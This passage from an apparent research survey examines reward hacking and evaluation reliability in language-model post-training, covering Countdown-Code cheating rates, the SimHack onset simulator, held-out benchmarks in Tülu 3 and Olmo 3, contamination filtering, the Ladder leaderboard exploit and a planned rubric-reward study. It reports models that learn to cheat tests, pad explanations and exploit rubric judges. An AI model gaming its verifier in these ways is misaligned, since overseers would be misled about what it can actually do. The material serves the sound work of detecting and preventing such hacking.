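With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning, hacking rose to between 80% and 90% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked.

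The researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and replaced some honest ones with cheats, to separate the effect of the cheats from that of fine-tuning itself. Hacking began sooner when 10% or 20% of the solutions were cheats than when 5% were. The filter had used the proxy reward, so it could not remove examples that exploited that reward.

*Countdown-Code* also shows that a hacking rate depends on how researchers sample the answers. The trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most probable token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1.

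*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the environment and included a control run trained directly on the true reward, which gives a realistic upper target for any remedy. A method that also rewarded resemblance to demonstrations nearly matched the control's accuracy with very little hacking, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

Selection error and leakiness describe the verifier or its interaction with an untrained model. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also modelled the training process to predict when hacking would become dominant. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

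For each training problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs. It also models how a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight training configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their ranking of the configurations had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Using five real runs of each configuration to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset therefore varies so much between seeds that even five full runs give only a rough estimate.

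Onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, as well as the initial hacking rate. When the researchers chose four problem orders using the simulator, real training reached onset 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

The method needs example runs from the same environment and a detector for the specific exploit. It can predict when a known exploit will spread, but not whether a policy will discover a new one.

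### Small models and artificial tasks

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which does not by itself invalidate them. Egashira and colleagues found the same three patterns (delay, plateau and collapse) in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and SimHack's predictions carried over from one small model to another almost seven times as large. But Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and even at that size the amount of damage changed with the implementation.

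A small model's failure to exploit a verifier is weaker evidence than its success. A more capable model may find a trigger that the small one never produced, and longer tasks offer more opportunities to find one. Zhang found no increase in wrongly rewarded programs in two other model families, even after 800 steps, but the tasks were short and the models could not edit the tests. In one of those families, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

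Artificial tasks also exaggerate how well researchers know the true objective. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on five real access-control policies with an exact list of reasons for each decision. The model that had learned to pad its explanations cited nearly every relevant feature and many irrelevant ones, and got the highest average score, 0.779. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the score clearly did not reflect the padding. Although the formula and the reasons were exact, the score only approximated the quality of an explanation. Reporting precision and recall separately made the padding easier to see, because recall was 0.965 but precision was only 0.702.

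## Development and unseen benchmarks in an open training recipe

Researchers also optimise against scores during post-training, when they try many data mixtures, settings and checkpoints and usually keep the version that scores highest. Even with a perfect verifier, this can favour a version that happens to suit the benchmarks or scored well on them by chance.

Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, divided its benchmarks into two suites. The researchers used the development suite to guide decisions throughout the project and scored their models on the unseen suite only at the end.

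| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Several safety tests | None |

If a recipe really improves mathematics, scores should rise on DeepMind Mathematics as well as on MATH. For instruction following, IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and IFEval-OOD does the same with different requirements. Models scored far lower on IFEval-OOD, whose requirements were unfamiliar to them.

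### Gains on the held-out tests

The institute used the same idea for Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) held out four benchmarks while developing the pretrained model. Two of these benchmarks have a clear counterpart among the development tests. The table gives Olmo 3's gains over its predecessor, OLMo 2, in percentage points.

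| Skill and model size | Development tests | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Programming, 7 billion parameters | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Programming, 32 billion parameters | 19.2 | 13.6 |

Most of the improvement carried over to the unseen benchmarks. The gains there were smaller, but the difference doesn't directly measure overfitting, because a one-point gain on a hard test can reflect more improvement than the same gain on an easy one.

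A single held-out test per skill can also mislead. Gaperon 8B, another open model, averaged 16.9% on the development tests in mathematics, while the smaller Olmo 3 averaged 54.7%. On DeepMind Mathematics, the held-out test, Gaperon scored 34.1% and Olmo 3 scored 23.7%. Gaperon's training data may have contained problems similar to those in the held-out test, or its answer style may have suited that test.

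Ettinger and colleagues developed their method for long documents on the RULER benchmark and kept HELMET for evaluating the final checkpoints. If they had overfitted to RULER, the Olmo 3 models should rank lower on HELMET than on RULER. At the greatest length tested, neither model did. The smaller model ranked third of six on both benchmarks, and the larger one ranked fourth of five on RULER and third on HELMET. The two benchmarks share some tasks, though mostly easy ones.

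A test held out at one stage can be used for development at another. BigBenchHard was one of the four held-out tests for the pretrained model, but the researchers used it to compare data mixtures in post-training. GPQA and AGIEval, which were unseen in Tülu 3, are in Olmo 3's main post-training suite, so they no longer provide an independent check on decisions made with that suite.

### The bias from picking the best

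Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 60, and each test score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear, on average, about 2.8 points better than it is.

| Candidates | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | Bias with a standard error of 1.5 points |
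|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Even a small search produces a noticeable bias. Ettinger and colleagues compared four learning rates in supervised fine-tuning and nine hand-made data mixtures in preference training. They chose by the average score across many benchmarks, which is less noisy than the score on a single benchmark, so the bias was probably smaller than the table suggests.

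Checkpoints from the same run also tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore reduces the bias from 2.8 points to 1.4.

Re-scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions removes the bias. The checkpoint was chosen partly because random error raised its first score by 2.8 points, and that error does not carry over to new questions. The new score is therefore 60 on average, although any one measurement can still be off by a point or two. Re-running the old questions with new sampling seeds removes only part of the bias, because the checkpoint may happen to be good at those particular questions.

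Choosing the best of several candidates still makes sense when they differ in true quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 will appear about 4 points above average, and about 2 of those points are real and will persist on fresh questions. But the fresh score has to be final, because a team that re-scores its top five checkpoints and picks the winner again is using the fresh questions as another selection test.

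Ettinger and colleagues chose between candidate models using both benchmark averages and a "vibe test", in which they judged answers to a set of questions by impression. In one case, limiting answer length during preference training lowered scores on mathematics, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers and kept the change. Such judgements can catch problems that the benchmarks miss, but they add another selection step that outsiders can't easily repeat.

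### Removing overlap between training data and tests

An unseen suite is useful only if the model hasn't trained on its questions. For all three stages of Olmo 3's post-training, the researchers used the filter from Tülu 3, which compares 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive tokens). It removes a training example if at least half of a test question's 8-grams also occur in that example. To avoid false matches, they ignored common phrases and mathematical passages made up mostly of single symbols.

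A test question of 40 tokens contains 33 8-grams, and the filter requires at least 17 of them to match. Changing one token in the middle breaks up to eight. Two well-spaced changes leave 17 matches, so the filter still removes the training example, but three leave only nine, so the example stays in the training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 training corpus for this kind of overlap. They used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find training examples with nearly the same content as a test question but different wording. They found such duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP. Training on duplicates raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points.

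MBPP consists of short, basic Python exercises, so similar exercises would appear in a large corpus even if nobody had copied the test. Deleting all of them would remove much ordinary teaching material. If they remain, a high MBPP score shows that a model can solve familiar exercises but is little evidence of how it handles new ones.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that combines exact matching, near-duplicate search and a comparison of meaning. The check covered 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, or about 5 million pairs. A search over a pretraining corpus of billions of documents has to be much cruder.

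Leaked test questions don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that one version of their data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on GSM8K than the one trained with the leaked questions. The suggested explanation is that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

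### Random rewards as a check for leaks

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether their clean-up had worked. They trained the Olmo 3 base model on their reinforcement-learning prompts with random rewards, as in the experiments on Qwen. They reasoned that if the model had memorised test answers, random rewards might bring them out and raise the scores. The scores stayed level or fell, which they took as evidence that the tests were clean.

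This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random rewards often fail to raise scores for reasons other than the absence of contamination, so a contaminated model could pass the check. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the base model is already strongly inclined towards that kind of task. With a broad range of prompts, random rewards damaged OLMo models in general. With only 100 mathematics prompts, an OLMo model's GSM8K score collapsed while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following held up.

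A positive control would show how sensitive the check is. The researchers could add some test questions to the midtraining data of a second copy of the model, then train it with the same random rewards. If its scores rose while the original's stayed level, the original result would be much more convincing. If neither rose, the check could not detect leaks in this model. The partial-prompt tests described earlier would provide separate evidence.

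### Practising the task without the questions

A model can also improve on a benchmark by training on similar tasks, without seeing any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, because developers may reasonably prepare a model for the tasks it will face. But it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of this training.

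Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test and picks at random on the rest, so its expected score is 70%. If it omits the letter of its answer in 30% of its responses, regardless of the question, its expected score falls to 49%. Training on a few thousand practice questions on other subjects could teach it to always give a letter, which would raise its score by 21 points without any new knowledge.

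One of the Olmo team's data experiments may contain an example. The team fine-tuned an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 instruction-following examples added.

| Benchmark | Reasoning examples only | With instruction following added |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.7% | 70.4% |
| MMLU | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| GPQA | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| MATH | 74.6% | 74.5% |

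The extra data was meant to produce the large gain on IFEval. The gain of almost 12 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is more surprising, since instruction-following examples are unlikely to teach that many facts. Better-formatted answers are a plausible reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

An 8-gram filter can't detect this kind of practice, and neither can a test set written after training if it uses the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. A post-training study could apply this by first training the base model briefly on the answer format. If the post-trained model still scores higher, the remaining gain can't come from the format alone.

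Different tests of the same skill also help. IFBench, like IFEval-OOD, uses requirements that differ from those in IFEval. The first version of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model scored 89.0% on IFEval but only 47.6% on IFBench. After much longer reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 93.8% and 68.1%. IFEval had little room left for improvement, so someone looking only at that benchmark would have missed most of the gain. However, IFBench is part of the main suite, so it is not an unseen test for Olmo 3.

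### How repeated use wears out a test

A held-out set gradually loses its value as researchers act on its results. Even if no one sees the questions, each score gives researchers a little information about the answers, which they use to decide what to try next. Prasad and colleagues distinguish this from leaks through the data, because the information reaches the model through the evaluator.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case, in which a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. A contestant submits 500 sheets of random answers and sees the score of each. By luck, the scores differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.3%. Then, for each question, the contestant takes the majority answer across all 500 sheets.

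The combined sheet gets about 71% of the questions right, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject. Each sheet contributes only a tiny advantage, but the vote adds up 500 of them. On fresh questions, the same method would score 50%.

Developers who compare checkpoints don't exploit scores this efficiently, so their tests stay reliable for longer. Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which hides most of the small differences that the contestant needs. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues add noise to the answers and reveal new information about the held-out set only when its result differs noticeably from the training result. Both methods allow a test to be reused more times, but not indefinitely.

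Public benchmarks become unreliable faster because many teams use them and the questions spread online. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped reporting scores on one of the best-known coding tests. The test's tasks came from public repositories, and gains on it increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The company recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, until new uncontaminated ones were ready.

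### Private testing before publication

Selection is harder to correct for when nobody outside the company knows how many candidates it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect of private testing on Chatbot Arena, where a company could test several variants and publish only the best. In the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with submitting a single model. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 57% of direct comparisons. Only a few companies knew that private testing was possible.

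Arena's operators disputed the analysis. They said every company was welcome to submit models for testing, and that one company's choice to run more tests did not make the system unfair to the others.

That reply concerns fairness between companies, but the published score may still be too high. The size of the error depends on how much the variants' scores differ and how much of that difference is due to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 50-point advantage for the best of 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If half of that variance comes from chance in the votes, about 25 of the 50 points will disappear when new users vote, and the rest reflects a better variant. Basing the published score only on votes cast after the variant is chosen would remove the part due to chance, while disclosing the number of variants would let readers estimate it.

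### Variants of the same question

Changing the names, numbers or wording of existing questions is an easy way to make new ones. GSM Symbolic does this for GSM8K by filling templates with new details. Ettinger and colleagues report nearly identical scores on the original questions for four pretrained models.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.3% | 61.2% |
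| Olmo 3 32B | 80.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.1% | 56.2% |

These models look equal on the original test but differ by more than 8 points on the variants. A larger drop than in comparable models is better evidence of memorisation than the drop alone, because some variants may be harder than the originals. GSM Symbolic was also one of Olmo 3's development tests, so an unseen check of that model would need newly generated variants.

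Variants can also show how reliable a model is. A model might answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try but get all five close variants of a question right only 86% of the time.

Occasional slips could account for the whole drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, will get all five attempts right 86% of the time (0.97⁵), even if rewording makes no difference. To separate slips from dependence on the original wording or details, researchers can ask the original question five times and five variants once each, then compare how often the model gets all five right. Slips affect both results, so if the variants are as hard as the original, a lower result on them means that the model depends on the original wording or details.

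## How the designs compare and how to combine them

None of the nine designs can separate all seven explanations of a higher score. Each design changes one part of an experiment and keeps the rest the same, so it tests one or two explanations well.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model (Gao and colleagues) | Prompts and gold model | Proxy and amount of optimisation | Late proxy gains are real improvement | The gold model shares the proxy's errors | 100,000 automatic comparisons, no new human ratings |
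| Length-only reward (Singhal and colleagues) | Base model, prompts and algorithm | The reward | The gain required a reward for content | Longer answers are also better | One more training run per dataset |
| Panel of judges (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Answers and rubric | The judge | Different questions or criteria caused the gap | The rubric is at fault, or the judges share errors | About 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs per run, plus three frontier judges |
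| Human approval and known answers (Wen, Zhong and colleagues) | Questions, time and tools | The model that wrote the answers | Approval rose because more answers were correct | The policy lacked the information to answer correctly | 45 human evaluators |
| Random reward (Shao and colleagues) | Base model, prompts and algorithm | The reward | A gain of this size needs correct rewards | Leaked questions or existing habits caused the gain | One more training run per reward and model |
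| Re-testing (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Tests, software and hardware | Published model and sampling seed | Unequal settings or lucky samples caused the gain | Leaked questions or a lucky training run caused it | No training, but up to ten runs per test |
| Hidden tests (Zhao and colleagues) | Program and specification | The test suite | A full visible score means that the program works | The hidden tests are harder | $33,000 to $39,000 in API charges |
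| Exact verifier (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Task, starting policy and exact score | The fault in the training verifier | Errors in the reference score caused the gap | Larger models or realistic tasks behave differently | About 30 hours on one laptop for the first set of runs |
| Unseen benchmarks (Tülu 3 and Olmo 3) | The finished model | Whether developers had used the benchmark | Tuning to the development tests explains the whole gain | Leaked questions or practice on similar tasks | No training, but the tests must stay unused |

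(Zhao and colleagues state a total of $38,904, but the amounts they list for each agent add up to $33,458.)

### What the designs share and where they differ

Every design combines a measurement kept separate from training with a comparison that isolates one cause, and either part can fail. The random-reward experiment isolated the effect of the reward but used leaked test questions. SpecBench kept its hidden tests secret, but its comparison did not separate gaming from the effect of the hidden tests being harder.

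The designs differ in how well researchers know the true objective. A gold model or an exact verifier can score every answer, but the objective is artificial. Experts such as doctors can judge the real task, but they work slowly, and persuasive answers can mislead them. Artificial objectives are therefore better for studying how models exploit a metric, and human judgement is better for deciding whether a particular model improved.

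Some designs measure a gap between two scores, and others count exploits directly. A gap can reveal an exploit that nobody expected, but it can also come from a difference in difficulty or from errors in either score. A count of how often an agent opens a planted solution file is easy to interpret but misses every other exploit. A team can use the gap to notice a problem, read the model's answers to identify the exploit, and then count how often it occurs.

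Checks before training take the least compute. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one for a medical rubric reward that adds up the criteria an answer meets. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Such an audit covers only the edits someone thought to try. Scoring checkpoints during training can reveal other exploits and show when they spread. Checks after training work on models that other people trained, but without saved checkpoints they cannot show when a problem began.

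### A reporting protocol

Studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol with six themes.

Researchers should report the verifier's name and version, its settings for extracting answers, its coverage, how finely it judges (whole answers or single criteria, for example), and any limit on its output. They should separately name the grader used for evaluation. Settings matter because four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms.

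Under the protocol, researchers should report the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a confidence interval. They should measure these on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because the rates can shift. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Researchers should also report the rate of invalid responses and whether verifier errors are random or systematic, and they should test false positives and false negatives separately. If the verifier is itself a model, they should try to fool it, because some model judges have approved a response consisting only of a colon.

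For training, the protocol includes a trusted reward alongside the training reward, results from both the final and the best checkpoint, pass@k with pass@1, and several seeds or a measure of variance. Its guidance is not to use entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign of healthy training.

The evaluation should include more than one model family, control runs with random and format rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for contamination. It should also break results down by problem and category, because averages can hide losses. In one study of self-generated rewards, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

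Some methods have no answer key and reward answers that match the policy's own majority answer. Researchers using them should report how often the rewards are correct, as well as how often the majority answers are. At the start of one run, only 37% of majority answers were correct but 92% of rewards were, because when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers did not match it, so they correctly earned no reward.

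Finally, researchers should audit the reference answers, since Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. Researchers should also use true reward to filter any solutions copied from a stronger model, and release their code and the verifier's verdicts.

The request for a second model family addresses the literature's heavy reliance on Qwen. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some of them also trained other models, but a peculiarity of Qwen's pretraining could still affect nearly every study. The trained policies also rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical.

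The protocol does not specify how many seeds to run or when to stop training, so a study could follow every item and still be too small to answer its question.

### A plan with 24 training runs

Suppose a team wants to know whether rubric-based training improves a model's answers to medical questions. The team plans an experiment with four arms, each a group of runs that use the same reward.

| Arm | Reward | What a comparison with the real reward tests |
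|---|---|---|
| Real reward | A cheap judge applies each question's rubric | – |
| Random reward | The cheap judge's scores, shuffled among the answers to each question | Whether the gain depends on rewarding the better answers |
| Surface-only reward | Length and formatting, regardless of content | Whether form alone explains the gain |
| Stronger verifier | A more accurate judge applies the same rubric | How much the cheap judge's mistakes matter |

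The team trains each of the four arms on two models, Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with three seeds each, for a total of 24 runs. At the speed of the 7-billion-parameter runs in the panel experiment, training would take about 36 days on 16 H100 GPUs.

The surface-only reward extends the earlier length formula:

reward = ½ × (1 − |len/L − 1|) + ½ × (1 − |f/F − 1|)

Here len is the answer's length and f is its number of headings and list items. The targets L and F are the averages of len and f that the real-reward runs reach by their last step, so the team trains those runs first. The team fixes the rule for setting the targets before any training, but can only calculate their values after those runs. All arms use the same KL penalty and training questions.

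The team holds out 1,300 questions from RubricHub's medical test set, using 300 to monitor training and 1,000 for the final evaluation. It scores the model's answers to the monitoring questions at steps 0, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400. The step-50 checkpoint matters because answers can get worse quickly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the average score on physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

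At each checkpoint, the cheap judge and a panel of three judges grade the same answers. No panel judge comes from a company that made one of the training judges. The team also tests each base model with a better prompt, because Chandak and colleagues argue that training should at least beat prompting. Altogether, the panel makes about 194,000 gradings, each covering one answer and its whole rubric.

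Doctors then compare answers without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote them. For each model family, they compare the real-reward policy with its base model on 200 questions and with the surface-only policy on another 200. They also mark 300 criteria on answers from the start of training and 300 on answers from the end, which gives error rates for all the judges.

The benchmarks should come from a different source than the training data. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports training on HealthBench conversations outside its Hard subset and testing on that subset. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports training on 4,000 HealthBench examples and testing on the other 1,000, with five seeds. These splits can detect memorisation of the training questions, but the training and test rubrics reward similar content.

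The team therefore keeps all of HealthBench out of training and reports two scores on it. One uses the ordinary criteria for each question, and the other uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised the ordinary score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the physician-agreed score from 54.1 to 26.0, with the same judge for both. The team also tests on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test that needs no judge, and HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of real clinician chats that is newer than both models.

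Every run ends at step 400, whatever its scores, and the main result comes from the last checkpoint. *MLToolBench* (2026) provides a precedent, since it used three seeds and did not select seeds or checkpoints by test performance. The team restarts any run that fails because of hardware, but a run whose answers collapse stays in the averages. The team may also report the checkpoint with the best panel score on the monitoring questions, provided it re-scores that checkpoint on the final 1,000 questions. Stopping at the first plateau would be risky because the reward trailed real learning by 50 to 100 steps in the runs that *What Broke & Why* describes.

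### What 24 runs can detect

The plan's precision depends on the standard deviation between training seeds. Estimates range from about 0.5 points or less for Zheng and colleagues' large code models to 4.4 points for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the closest match to this plan, most medical results varied by about 1 to 3 points, so the team assumes 2.

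The difference between two arms, averaged over both families, then has a standard error of 2 × √(2/6), or about 1.2 points. If all arms vary equally, the plan has a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the 5% significance level. Within one family, the true difference has to be almost 6 points for the same chance of detection. In the panel experiment, the policies trained with the weak and strong verifiers ended 3.9 points apart on HealthBench, which is close to the smallest difference this plan can reliably detect.

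If the standard deviation were 5 points, as *What Broke & Why* assumes, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take 16 seeds per arm. The book describes such a gain as defensible at three seeds in one caption, but its formula and table both give 16. The team should therefore recalculate the plan's precision after the first three seeds finish.

### Reading five patterns of results

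The table gives invented results for five possible outcomes. The middle columns show gains in points over the base model, and the last column shows how often doctors prefer the real-reward policy to its base model.

| Pattern | Cheap judge, real reward | Panel, real reward | Panel, random reward | Panel, surface-only reward | Panel, stronger verifier | Doctors' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
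| Only the cheap judge's score rises | +20 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +9 | 48% |
| Random rewards work as well | +12 | +8 | +8 | +3 | +8 | 62% |
| Surface-only rewards work as well | +15 | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 | 52% |
| The panel and the doctors disagree | +18 | +12 | 0 | +4 | +14 | 30% |
| All checks agree | +14 | +11 | 0 | +3 | +12 | 68% |

If the cheap judge's score rises while the panel's stays flat, the policy has probably exploited the cheap judge. The stronger-verifier arm supports this, because the same rubric produced a real gain when the judge made fewer mistakes. If the panel's score were flat in that arm too, the model might be unable to learn the task this way. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers would be a useful extra control. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it raised the score on physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3, which showed that the model could improve.

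Equal gains under real and random rewards mean the gain is not evidence for the rubric. The model may still have become more useful, as the doctors' 62% suggests, perhaps by making better use of what it already knew. The team should look at each model family separately, because a gain from random rewards in Qwen alone would suggest that its pretraining is responsible. The two rewards may also have changed the answers in different ways, so doctors should compare answers from the two trained policies directly.

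When the surface-only reward works as well as the real one, the rubric's content has added nothing that the panel can measure. Longer and tidier answers can help readers, but the doctors' 52% is no evidence that they did here. Shortening the answers did little to repair the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1.

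If the panel prefers the trained policy but doctors prefer the base model, the rubric is the most likely cause, especially since a stronger verifier did not help. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out, but how the criteria are combined into a score also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a control that kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only when all the criteria in a group were met. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that ordinary training had lost. The team could add a similar arm to its study.

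When all checks agree, the team has good evidence that the rubric improved the answers, but only for these models and kinds of question. The judges and doctors could also all have missed the same error, such as a false claim that only a specialist would recognise. The team should also check that the base model with the better prompt does not perform as well as the trained policy.

### The same study with eight runs

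A third of the training budget is enough for eight runs. Training two seeds of each arm in one family is better for testing the rewards than training one seed of each arm in both families, because with one seed the team could not tell variation between seeds from differences between families. The two-seed design would take about 12 days on the same GPUs and need roughly a third of the panel gradings and 260 comparisons by doctors instead of 800.

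| | 24 runs, both families | 8 runs, one family |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a difference between arms | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Difference detected with 90% probability | 4 points | 9 points |
| 95% interval around a measured difference | ±2.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| Chance of missing a random-reward effect that appears in half of runs | 12.5% per family | 25% |

The smaller study could still reveal serious exploitation, because the gap between a training judge and a reference judge can exceed 40 points. It could also detect a gain of about 6 points over the base model, since the base model adds no variation between seeds. But it would often miss the difference between a weaker and a stronger verifier. Even if the real and random rewards produced equal measured gains, the real reward could still be better by more than 5 points.

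The last row of the table is based on what Mao and colleagues found for one OLMo-2 checkpoint. If random-reward runs vary this much, the figures in the other rows are too optimistic for comparisons with the random-reward arm.

The team would also lose any evidence that the result holds outside one model family. Choosing Olmo over Qwen would at least add results on the less-studied family, and the team could repeat the most important comparison on Qwen later.

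Shortening the runs would be a worse way to save money. If the panel experiment had stopped at step 200, it would have missed the weak-verifier policy's decline on HealthBench.
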